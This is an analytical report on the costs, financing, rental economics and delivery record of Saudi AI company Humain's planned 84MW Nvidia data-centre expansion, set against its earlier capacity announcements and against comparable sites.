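| Humain receives a share of revenue | Sales of $20 million per megawatt, half for Humain | $500 million |

The income is five to six times higher if Humain owns the GPUs, but Humain would have to buy 15,000 of them and earn from them long enough to recover their cost.

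## What the plan costs and who pays

Humain has not given a price for the 84MW plan. The equipment and buildings would probably cost between $2.9 billion and $4.6 billion, depending mainly on the price of a Vera Rubin rack. Aramco is putting about $2.6 billion in cash into Humain in 2026, and Infra has agreed to lend the company up to $667 million, but no published source links either sum to the plan. To recover its costs, Humain would have to rent out each Rubin GPU for roughly $4 to $7 an hour, or $7 to $10 at first if rental prices then fall by a quarter each year.

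### Buildings and electrical works

MEED estimates that the contract tendered for Humain's 100MW data centre at its Al-Saad site in Riyadh is worth $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. An engineering, procurement and construction contract like this one normally covers the building, its power supply and its cooling, but not the servers.

Humain's contracts with MIS cost almost the same per megawatt. The original 50MW costs SAR 1.88 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Nexithon Technologies puts the enlarged 250MW contract at more than SAR 8.77 billion, or about $9.4 million per megawatt.

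Smaller data centres can cost much more per megawatt. Infra and Arab National Bank are financing four with a combined capacity of 19.2MW and an investment value of SAR 1.32 billion, or $18.3 million per megawatt, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi Infrastructure Fund, anb finance SAR 1.32 bn 4 data centers*. That figure may include land and computers, and four small sites cannot share a substation or cooling plant, so it is a poor basis for estimating the cost of a 50MW building.

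A reasonable cost estimate for the 84MW plan is $9.4 million to $13 million per megawatt. The upper figure is the Al-Saad price plus 30% for land, design, grid connections and overruns.

### Servers, racks and networking

Nvidia does not publish prices for the HGX B300 or the Vera Rubin NVL72, and large buyers negotiate their own. The equipment prices in this table are therefore assumptions. The totals exclude value-added tax.

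| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 750 HGX B300 servers | $338 million ($450,000 each) | $450 million ($600,000 each) |
| 292 Vera Rubin racks | $1,460 million ($5 million each) | $2,336 million ($8 million each) |
| Networking, storage and other servers | $270 million (15% of the above) | $697 million (25% of the above) |
| Buildings and electrical works | $790 million ($9.4 million per megawatt) | $1,092 million ($13 million per megawatt) |
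| **Total** | **$2.9 billion** | **$4.6 billion** |

The range can be checked against figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave investors in August 2025. He said a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At that rate, 84MW would cost $4.2 billion to $5 billion, including about $2.9 billion for Nvidia's products. Huang was talking about an earlier generation of chips and did not say what his gigawatt measured, but his figures suggest that the upper half of the range is more realistic.

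The price of a Vera Rubin rack affects the total most. Raising it from $5 million to $8 million, with everything else at the low figure, adds $1 billion. Construction costs matter much less. Even at $18.3 million per megawatt, the figure for the four small data centres, the high total would rise only to about $5 billion.

Humain may not have to pay all of this. The US customer's racks and their networking account for $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. If the customer buys them, Humain and its partners would need $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion. Phase one will probably go into rented halls, which would replace another $130 million to $180 million of construction costs with rent.

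### Aramco's cash

Humain's largest known source of new money is Aramco. PIF and Aramco announced their completed deal in a press release, published in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). Aramco took 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. In return, Aramco is contributing about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets of undisclosed value.

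The cash goes to Humain itself, which can spend it on chips and buildings. If Aramco received shares in proportion to its contribution, the cash alone implies that Humain is worth at least about $5.4 billion, and the other assets would raise that figure. The 84MW plan would then cost more than half of Humain's minimum value.

Aramco's cash contribution to Humain is small relative to the cash the oil company generates. Its free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). At that rate, Aramco generates enough to cover its whole contribution in about nine days.

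Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain took about a year from outline terms to closing, even though Aramco and PIF are both state-controlled and wanted the same outcome. They signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). In its results the following month, Aramco (2025) mentioned only a plan to buy "a significant minority stake". By comparison, Humain has about eight months between announcing the 84MW plan and the US customer's target date.

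Aramco's $2.6 billion would cover 58% to 92% of the plan's estimated cost, but Humain has many other uses for the money. The 250MW contract with MIS alone would use almost nine-tenths of it, although part of that contract is for the 50MW building that may house the US customer. Humain also wants 3GW of data centres by 2030, which would cost about $100 billion to $160 billion at the plan's estimated cost per megawatt if Humain owned all the equipment.

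### The Infra loans

Infra's two loans are much smaller, and most of the money is for power connections. The combined ceiling of SAR 2.5 billion comes from the joint announcement that Infra and Humain made on 9 November, which TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) carried. Arab News confirms that the loans pay for GPUs, substations and grid connections. The division between the two comes from Nexithon Technologies, which attributes it to the same announcement:

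- Up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293 million) for GPUs and their installation, covering an IT load of roughly 25MW.
- Up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, sized for up to 1GW of future IT load.

The lender and borrower had signed a "Strategic Financing Framework Agreement" at Davos in January, with non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to fund up to 250MW of data centres (Infra, 2026). The November loans turn a little over half of that sum into signed loan agreements. According to Nexithon Technologies, neither party has disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has drawn.

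Infra will lend at most $11.7 million per megawatt (the GPU loan divided by its 25MW), which is not the full price of the equipment. Lenders normally finance only part of a purchase, so that the borrower takes the first loss if the equipment falls in value. If $11.7 million bought all the computing equipment for a megawatt, one HGX B300 server with its share of the networking would cost about $218,000, less than half the low assumption in the table. At the table's prices, that equipment costs $24 million to $42 million per megawatt, so the loan would cover 28% to 49% of it. Humain would have to find another $300 million to $750 million to equip the 25MW.

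Nexithon Technologies also lists Infra's published conditions for such loans. A project needs an IT load of at least 10MW and a building designed for maintenance without a shutdown (the "Tier III" standard). Its operator should aim for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4 or lower. When the financing closes, customers must have contracted for at least 50% of the capacity or be in "advanced negotiation" for it.

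The 84MW plan could meet these conditions. The US customer accounts for about 60% of the megawatts, so Infra could count the whole plan as sufficiently leased before that customer signs, if negotiations are far enough along. Humain Cloud's 34MW would be less likely to qualify on its own, because customers who rent by the hour do not commit to future capacity.

The loans are large for Infra, which was set up with SAR 200 billion of capital but has lent it slowly. Its direct commitments from 2022 to mid-2025 totaled SAR 8.6 billion, according to Zawya. Humain's loans equal 29% of that amount. In an interview republished by GulfBase (2026), Infra's chief executive, Esmail bin Mohammad Alsallom, presented the January agreement as an extension of the fund's support for new types of infrastructure with growing demand.

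### What rent would pay for the machines

Whether the plan makes money depends on how much rent each GPU earns before it becomes obsolete. The following example is for one Rubin GPU that Humain owns:

- **Equipment:** $108,000, from a rack price of $6.5 million plus 20% for networking and storage.
- **Building:** $33,000, from $10 million per megawatt and 300 GPUs per megawatt, spread over 20 years.
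- **Electricity:** $1,700 a year at the industrial tariff, with a full load and a PUE of 1.2.
- **Staff, repairs and insurance:** $5,400 a year, or 5% of the equipment price.
- **Cost of capital:** 8% a year, as the average return that lenders and shareholders require.

Owning and running one GPU costs about $43,000 a year if it lasts four years and $34,000 if it lasts six. These estimates rest on assumed values for the equipment price, running costs, cost of capital and building life. At 90% utilisation, customers pay for 7,884 hours a year, so the GPU breaks even at about $5.50 an hour over four years and $4.30 over six.

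The last column of the table shows the starting rent Humain would need if prices fell by 25% each year after the first, assuming the GPU is worth nothing at the end of its life.

| Useful life | Utilisation | Break-even rent, constant price | Break-even starting rent, price falling 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 90% | $5.50 | $7.80 |
| Four years | 70% | $7.00 | $10.00 |
| Six years | 90% | $4.30 | $7.40 |
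| Six years | 70% | $5.50 | $9.50 |

Using the GPUs for six years instead of four lowers the break-even rent by more than a dollar at either utilisation if prices stay constant. If prices fall, the reduction is only about 40 cents at 90% utilisation, because the GPU earns little in its fifth and sixth years. A longer useful life helps Humain much only if old GPUs still rent for a decent price.

A $1 million change in the rack price changes the break-even rent by 55 to 75 cents at 90% utilisation. Electricity has little effect, since paying the higher commercial tariff would add about 14 cents.

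Leaving out the cost of capital, the rent would take 5.8 years to repay the $141,000 spent on the GPU and its share of the building, at 90% utilisation and a constant $4 an hour. At $7.60 an hour, the rent that would match Together AI's sales forecast per megawatt, it would take 2.7 years. If rents fall by 25% a year, repayment would take 4.5 years from a starting rent of $7.60, while a starting rent of $4 would recover only 43% of the money in six years.

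Newer chips push rents down because they do the same work more cheaply, and phase one already faces that risk. With a server price of $525,000 and the same method, a B300 GPU breaks even at a rent of $3.10 to $4.00 an hour. A Rubin GPU costs more but is about 2.6 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. A competitor with Rubin racks could therefore sell the same amount of 4-bit computing for about half what it costs Humain to provide on phase one's servers. Vera Rubin will already be in service elsewhere when Humain starts installing those servers, so Humain can't count on several years at today's rents.

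The length of the US customer's contract matters about as much as its price, because a fixed-price lease would protect Humain from falling rents only while it lasted. If the customer leased the GPUs at $4 an hour and paid for every hour, the lease would have to run for more than five and a half years for Humain to break even. After a four-year lease at that price, Humain would still have to earn back part of its investment from four-year-old GPUs.

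### The search for outside investors

Humain is looking for private money because the Saudi government is limiting its spending. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said in an interview with Hancock that PIF has told the companies it owns to rely less on state funds. Davis called Humain's planned stock market listing "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". Amin aims to list Humain in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

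A 2029 listing would come too late to pay for the 84MW plan, since Humain wants the plan's GPUs installed in 2027. Davis also pointed out that investors would be buying shares in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead. They would want audited evidence that the first data centres make money. The 84MW of capacity should have been running for more than a year by then, and its results could affect how much Humain can raise for much larger projects.

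A planned investment fund could help sooner. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and international investors to help finance the 250MW it is building with MIS, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). That capacity could eventually grow to 1GW.

The fund appears to be sized for the buildings alone. It comes to $10 million per megawatt, almost exactly what the buildings cost and far too little to cover the GPUs as well. That would suit cautious investors, because a building with a power connection can outlast several generations of chips. Humain, its lenders or its customers would then have to pay for the equipment that loses value fastest. If the fund takes over the 50MW building meant for the US customer, Humain could recover about $500 million of its own money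 and spend it on racks.

TRENDS MENA reported in January that Humain and Infra were also considering a separate data-centre investment platform that would bring in institutional investors. EnterpriseAM described Infra's framework agreement as a shift from signing preliminary deals with foreign companies to using Saudi institutions' money. By September, Humain was seeking foreign money too, which suggests that domestic institutions alone would not fully fund its plans.

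Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if companies deliver only about half of the data centre capacity they have announced. The 84MW plan would need loans of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion if debt made up the same share of its funding. Infra's GPU loan would cover less than a seventh of that borrowing, even if Humain used all of it for the plan.

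Outside investors could also help Humain obtain chips. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain is preparing for an arrangement with Washington like the one G42 has in the UAE. American shareholders would give US officials more familiar owners to deal with. PIF and Aramco now own all of Humain, so a large American stake would reduce the share of one or both.

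### Does state backing make the plan safe?

Humain's owners give lenders a strong reason to finance the plan. Even the high estimate of $4.6 billion is about a sixth of Aramco's free cash flow in one quarter. If the US customer withdrew or rents collapsed, PIF and Aramco could keep paying Humain's debts while it looked for new tenants. Nexithon Technologies makes a similar point about the Infra loans. It says Humain borrowed as part of a state-backed group, without a finished campus and a signed tenant as security, so its credit depends more on its shareholders than on its customers.

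State backing also makes borrowing cheaper. If Humain's cost of capital were 5%, a Rubin GPU with a six-year life would break even at $3.90 an hour at 90% utilisation. A private company paying 12% would need $4.80. That 90-cent advantage is useful, but a 25% annual fall in the hourly price would cost Humain more than three times as much.

This protection has limits. As shareholders, PIF and Aramco do not have to repay a company's debts unless they sign a guarantee, and PIF wants its companies to draw less on state money. Aramco has said how much cash it will contribute in 2026 but has not published a figure for 2027, when most of the phase two bills would arrive.

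State support can also make demand look stronger than it is. Aramco plans to use Humain's computers across the oil business and has invested in Together AI. Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to hire staff in the kingdom. Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". If Humain invests in a start-up that then rents its GPUs, the start-up pays part of the rent with Humain's own money.

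Infra's lending conditions are only a partial check on this. A project can meet the 50% rule with customers who have not signed, and none of the conditions that Nexithon Technologies lists requires customers to be independent of Humain's owners. It is also unclear whether Humain charges itself and its owners market prices for computing. If it charges less, it could lose money even on machines that are almost fully used.

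These arguments concern different risks. State backing makes it likely that Humain can pay for the equipment and repay its loans, but it does not make the computers worth what they cost. State backing may be enough for a lender with a guarantee from PIF or Aramco, but an investor in the building fund or the stock market listing needs customers who pay market prices with their own money.

The unnamed US customer could provide much better evidence of demand than Humain Cloud, if it has no financial ties to Humain's owners. Private lenders could lend against the predictable income from a 50MW lease lasting several years. Humain Cloud's 34MW, estimated to cost $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion, has no such contract and depends much more on the state's willingness to wait for customers.

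## What Humain has announced and what it has delivered

Humain has announced more than a gigawatt of computing capacity since May 2025, but the only running Nvidia system with a published size appears to be Humain Cloud's 1.1MW cluster. Humain's AMD systems are probably much larger, though neither Humain nor AMD has disclosed their size in megawatts. The 84MW plan equals 17% of the 500MW that Humain planned to build with Nvidia by 2030. It most likely sets dates for part of that earlier plan and adds little new capacity.

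### The main promises

| Announced | Promise | Deadline | Binding? | Running by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Up to 500MW of Nvidia systems | May 2030 | No contract published | 1.1MW at Humain Cloud |
| May 2025 | First 18,000 GB300 GPUs, part of the 500MW | 2026 | Reported as an order, terms undisclosed | No confirmed installation |
| August 2025 | Data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, up to 100MW each | Second quarter of 2026 | No | Openings unconfirmed |
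| October 2025 | 200MW of Qualcomm systems | Start in 2026 | No contract published | Size undisclosed |
| October 2025 | Two campuses, with 50MW added each quarter | None | No | Total undisclosed |
| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US | November 2028 | No | About 470 at Humain Cloud (calculated) |
| November 2025 | Site of at least 500MW with xAI | None | Framework agreement | No confirmed installation |
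| November 2025 | Up to 150,000 accelerators with Amazon | None at first; up to 50MW by 2028 since September 2026 | No | No confirmed installation |
| November 2025 | Up to 1GW with AMD and Cisco | 2030 | Joint venture, but the capacity is a target | First systems live, size undisclosed |
| May 2025, later raised | 1.9GW in total, then 3GW | 2030 | No | Roughly 31MW at most, from published figures |

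The largest announced figures are goals rather than purchases. NVIDIA (2025) and Humain announced a "projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts", which sets no minimum. Humain called the 600,000 GPUs "plans" and warned investors that results could differ materially from its expectations. Amazon also used the word "plans" for its 150,000 accelerators.

The xAI site depends on a framework agreement, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Such agreements usually leave purchases to later contracts. SemiAnalysis described Humain's first agreement with Qualcomm, a May 2025 memorandum, as non-binding. It described the first 18,000 GB300s as an order, which would make those GPUs the firmest commitment of 2025.

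Humain's capacity promises overlap, so adding them up gives a misleading total. Its agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and xAI, plus the joint venture, come to 2.7GW if AMD's original 500MW is counted separately. But that 500MW probably became part of the joint venture's 1GW, and the xAI site would use Nvidia chips, so some of its capacity may count toward the Nvidia targets.

The two Nvidia targets overlap as well. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* treats the November figure as a revision of the May plan, with American sites added. At about 142kW for a rack of 72 GB300s, 600,000 GPUs need almost 1.2GW, while the original 500MW would power only about 250,000.

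### The targets for 2030 and 2034

Soon after Humain's launch, Amin told the Financial Times that he wanted 1.9GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.6GW by 2034, EnterpriseAM reported. He put the cost at about $77 billion, or $11.7 million per megawatt for 6.6GW. That is not much more than Humain now pays for buildings alone, so his estimate probably left out most of the computers.

In October 2025 Amin announced plans for about 6GW of data centres, as Saba and Ramadan (2025) reported for Reuters. Almost a year later, when an infrastructure contractor joined Humain's 6GW campus project, the campus was still at the design stage.

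Humain has since raised its 2030 target to 3GW, but that figure is less well documented. Hancock and Middle East AI News still gave the target as 1.9GW in September 2026.

Either target would require a much faster pace than Humain has shown. If it has about 31MW running at the end of 2026, it needs to add about 117MW every quarter to reach 1.9GW by the end of 2030, or 186MW to reach 3GW. All of Saudi Arabia added about 400MW between 2021 and early 2026. Humain would have to add that much every ten months to reach the lower target and roughly every six months to reach the higher one.

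Humain's own stated pace was slower. Saudi Compute, an anonymous website, describes two Humain campuses in Riyadh with 11 data centres of 200MW each, and says the company is adding 50MW every quarter. Even if Humain had kept that pace from the start of 2026, it would have only 1GW by the end of 2030.

### What is running

Humain's first known delivery from Nvidia came at the end of 2025. Amin announced it on LinkedIn on 29 December, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), without giving the model or number of GPUs. He wanted everything running before the new year, which would be realistic only for a small shipment to a hall that already had power, cooling and networking.

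Humain Cloud opened eight months later. The December shipment may have supplied its 1.1MW cluster, but Humain has not confirmed this.

The AMD systems are the more substantial delivery. AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that its MI355X GPUs were serving Humain's customers, but did not say how many there were or how much power they used. Middle East AI News reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the site the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States. Amin said that Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026.

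Each MI355X can draw 1.4kW, so 13,000 would need about 18MW for the GPUs alone. The whole cluster would need about 30MW at the 2.3kW per GPU that Humain allows in phase one of the 84MW plan. But Amin was describing a goal for the year, so the number running in August could have been much smaller.

| System | Company statement | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia HGX B300 | 1.1MW, more than 90% in use | About 470 GPUs |
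| AMD MI355X | Live in August, 13,000 GPUs to be deployed in 2026 | Up to about 30MW |
| Qualcomm accelerators | Adobe to move some AI work onto them | Unknown |

If Amin met his AMD goal, Humain has about 31MW of Nvidia and AMD systems, or under 2% of the 1.9GW target. All these figures come from Humain and its suppliers, who have an interest in showing progress. Satellite images of cooling equipment and substations would give a more independent estimate.

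It is unclear how much of Humain's first two data centres has opened. Semafor reported that Humain had secured enough electricity for a 100MW data centre due in 2026. Saudi Compute lists both sites as live, but its entry gives a second-quarter opening date under a first-quarter heading and may only repeat the plan. The AMD systems must be in a data hall somewhere, so it is plausible that one of the two sites has partly opened.

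### The first 18,000 GPUs

Humain's first 18,000 GB300s can be followed from their announcement until late 2025:

- **May 2025:** Nvidia and Humain announced them as a single supercomputer. Amin planned to start buying chips within 30 days for a 50MW data centre that would open in 2026.
- **August 2025:** Humain had approval from Saudi regulators to buy them and was waiting for the US government, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).
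- **November 2025:** Washington approved exports to Humain. On the same day, Humain assigned about 18,000 GB300s, "the first cluster announced earlier this year", to its project with xAI.
- **December 2025:** Humain received its first Nvidia shipment, which may or may not have included some of them.

Humain does not seem to have announced since then that this supercomputer is running. The cloud cluster it presented in September 2026 uses HGX B300 servers instead. The supercomputer was probably not in use by then, because with 18,000 GPUs it would be 38 times as large as that cluster, and Humain would have had good reason to present it at the same event.

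The original plan was technically reasonable. The GPUs would fill exactly 250 racks and need about 35.5MW, or about 50MW for the whole building at a PUE of 1.4. Humain may have lacked a suitable building or delayed the purchase to buy newer chips.

The 84MW plan may include a new version of this supercomputer. The unnamed US customer's block is similar in power and number of GPUs to the cluster Humain had intended for xAI. But 50MW is a common size for such deals, and xAI had little reason to conceal its name after publicly announcing a much larger site with Humain.

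If the 18,000 GB300s arrived, they used more than half of Humain's known export allowance of 35,000. The remaining 17,000 would not cover the 19,800 GB300 equivalents needed for the existing Nvidia systems and the 34MW that is probably for Humain Cloud, so Humain's suppliers would need further export permission even without the US customer.

### The xAI site

Elon Musk announced the xAI site at an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). It would be xAI's first large data centre outside the United States, and xAI would use it to train its Grok models and answer users' requests. The agreement also covered a wider network of data centres and the use of Grok across Saudi Arabia. Humain gave no opening date for the site.

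Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before xAI became part of SpaceX, according to Martin in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*. The merger took place in February 2026 (Electrek, 2026). SpaceX therefore now decides how much xAI spends in Saudi Arabia, and Humain probably owns a small share of SpaceX.

Neither Humain nor xAI appears to have reported that construction has begun or that any of the site is running. Nothing public connects Humain's known building contracts to xAI. Hancock listed xAI among Humain's partners in September 2026, which suggests the project has not been dropped but is weak evidence of progress.

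Inexperience is unlikely to be the cause. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI built Colossus 1, a Memphis site with more than 200,000 GPUs, in 122 days. By September 2025 it was also working on a gigawatt site. xAI is probably either prioritizing its American sites or still waiting for chips, power or final terms in Saudi Arabia.

### How the Amazon and AMD plans changed

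Humain said Amazon would deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in a Riyadh "AI Zone" under their November 2025 agreement. Amazon said the agreement covered up to 150,000 accelerators, including its own Trainium chips, so some of the chips Humain counted as Nvidia's would be Amazon's.

In September 2026 Amazon and Humain set a much smaller goal of up to 50MW by 2028, according to MCIT. That is enough for about 25,000 GB300s, a sixth of the original 150,000 accelerators. Trainium chips could raise the total, but 50MW would give 150,000 accelerators only a third of a kilowatt each. So either the 50MW is a first stage, or the companies have scaled back the project without announcing it.

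The joint venture with AMD and Cisco was meant to begin with 100MW of MI450 GPUs in 2026, according to Saudi Compute. By August 2026 the partners were planning up to 250MW of the MI400 series, which includes the MI450. They expect to start installing the GPUs in 2027 and to have the first capacity running in the second half of that year.

The first large block would therefore arrive about a year late, at up to two and a half times the original size. Until then, customers can use the MI355X systems that are already running. AMD still says the venture is on track for 1GW by 2030, but three-quarters of that capacity would have to come after the 250MW block.

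### A slice of old promises or new capacity

If the 84MW plan counts toward the earlier targets, it accounts for 17% of the 500MW, 4.5% of the 600,000 GPUs and 2.8% of the 3GW. If it is additional, Humain's Nvidia target for 2030 has grown from 500MW to 584MW.

The case for additional capacity rests mostly on wording. The National's summary of the plan referred to "new capacity", EconoTimes wrote that the partnership "would add" up to 84MW, and Humain called the plan an expansion. But machines that are new compared with what Humain already runs could still count toward a target from 2025.

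There is better evidence that Humain is scheduling some of the capacity it had already promised. The 34MW not meant for the US customer matches the cloud's earlier expansion plan, and Ismail reported that Humain presented the cloud as part of its Nvidia strategy, including the 500MW target. The 34MW therefore almost certainly counts toward that target.

It is less clear whether the US customer's 50MW counts toward Humain's totals, because that customer might buy its own racks. Humain would probably count them anyway. Its November 2025 announcement of 600,000 GPUs also described the cluster for xAI and the GPUs that Amazon would manage, so Humain does not seem to limit its totals to machines it runs itself.

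Humain has also announced the same machines more than once. It announced the 18,000 GB300s first as part of the 500MW plan and then as part of the xAI project. The 84MW would be additional only if Humain had raised its Nvidia target, and it has not announced an increase. The 50MW is probably a new contract that counts toward the existing target.

Humain could still reach its 500MW target under the plan. By the end of August 2027, a little under halfway through the five years, it would have about 85MW of Nvidia systems, including the existing cluster. It would then need to add about 13MW a month until May 2030, which is less than the 50MW per quarter (about 17MW a month) it was supposedly already adding in 2025.

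The target of 600,000 GPUs looks unattainable. The 84MW plan and the existing cluster total about 27,500 GPUs, which leaves about 572,500 to install in the 15 months before November 2028. Humain would need to install almost 40,000 a month, more than the 84MW plan includes in total. American sites and undisclosed orders could reduce the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it.

### How the plan compares with other sites

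The table compares sites by total facility power, including cooling. Humain's 84MW is probably IT load, so the table lists it as about 101MW, assuming a PUE of 1.2. The figures for Wuhu, Lake Mariner and Abilene are Epoch AI's estimates from late 2026, and those for xAI's sites are from September 2025.

| Site or plan | Facility power | Size relative to the 84MW plan |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's 84MW plan, all locations | About 101MW | 1 |
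| Huawei, Wuhu, China | 199MW | 2 times |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200MW (announced) | 2 times |
| Anthropic, Lake Mariner, US | 210MW | 2 times |
| xAI, Colossus 1, US | About 300MW | 3 times |
| OpenAI, Abilene, US | 824MW | 8 times |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000MW (announced) | 10 times |
| xAI, Colossus 2, US | About 1,000MW (planned) | 10 times |

Stargate UAE is the closest regional comparison. G42 is building it in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American partners, as part of a campus planned to reach 5GW. Its first phase was due in 2026, according to SceneNow. That phase would have twice the power of Humain's plan and, if it kept to its schedule, would open before most of Humain's GPUs arrive. Humain's 6GW campus would be larger than the whole Abu Dhabi campus but is at a much earlier stage.

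Humain's plan compares better with Chinese sites on computing speed, because Nvidia's chips compute faster with the same power. Humain's 27,000 GPUs would roughly match the Wuhu site's 97,000 H100 equivalents (an H100 reaches about 1 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic) with half the power.
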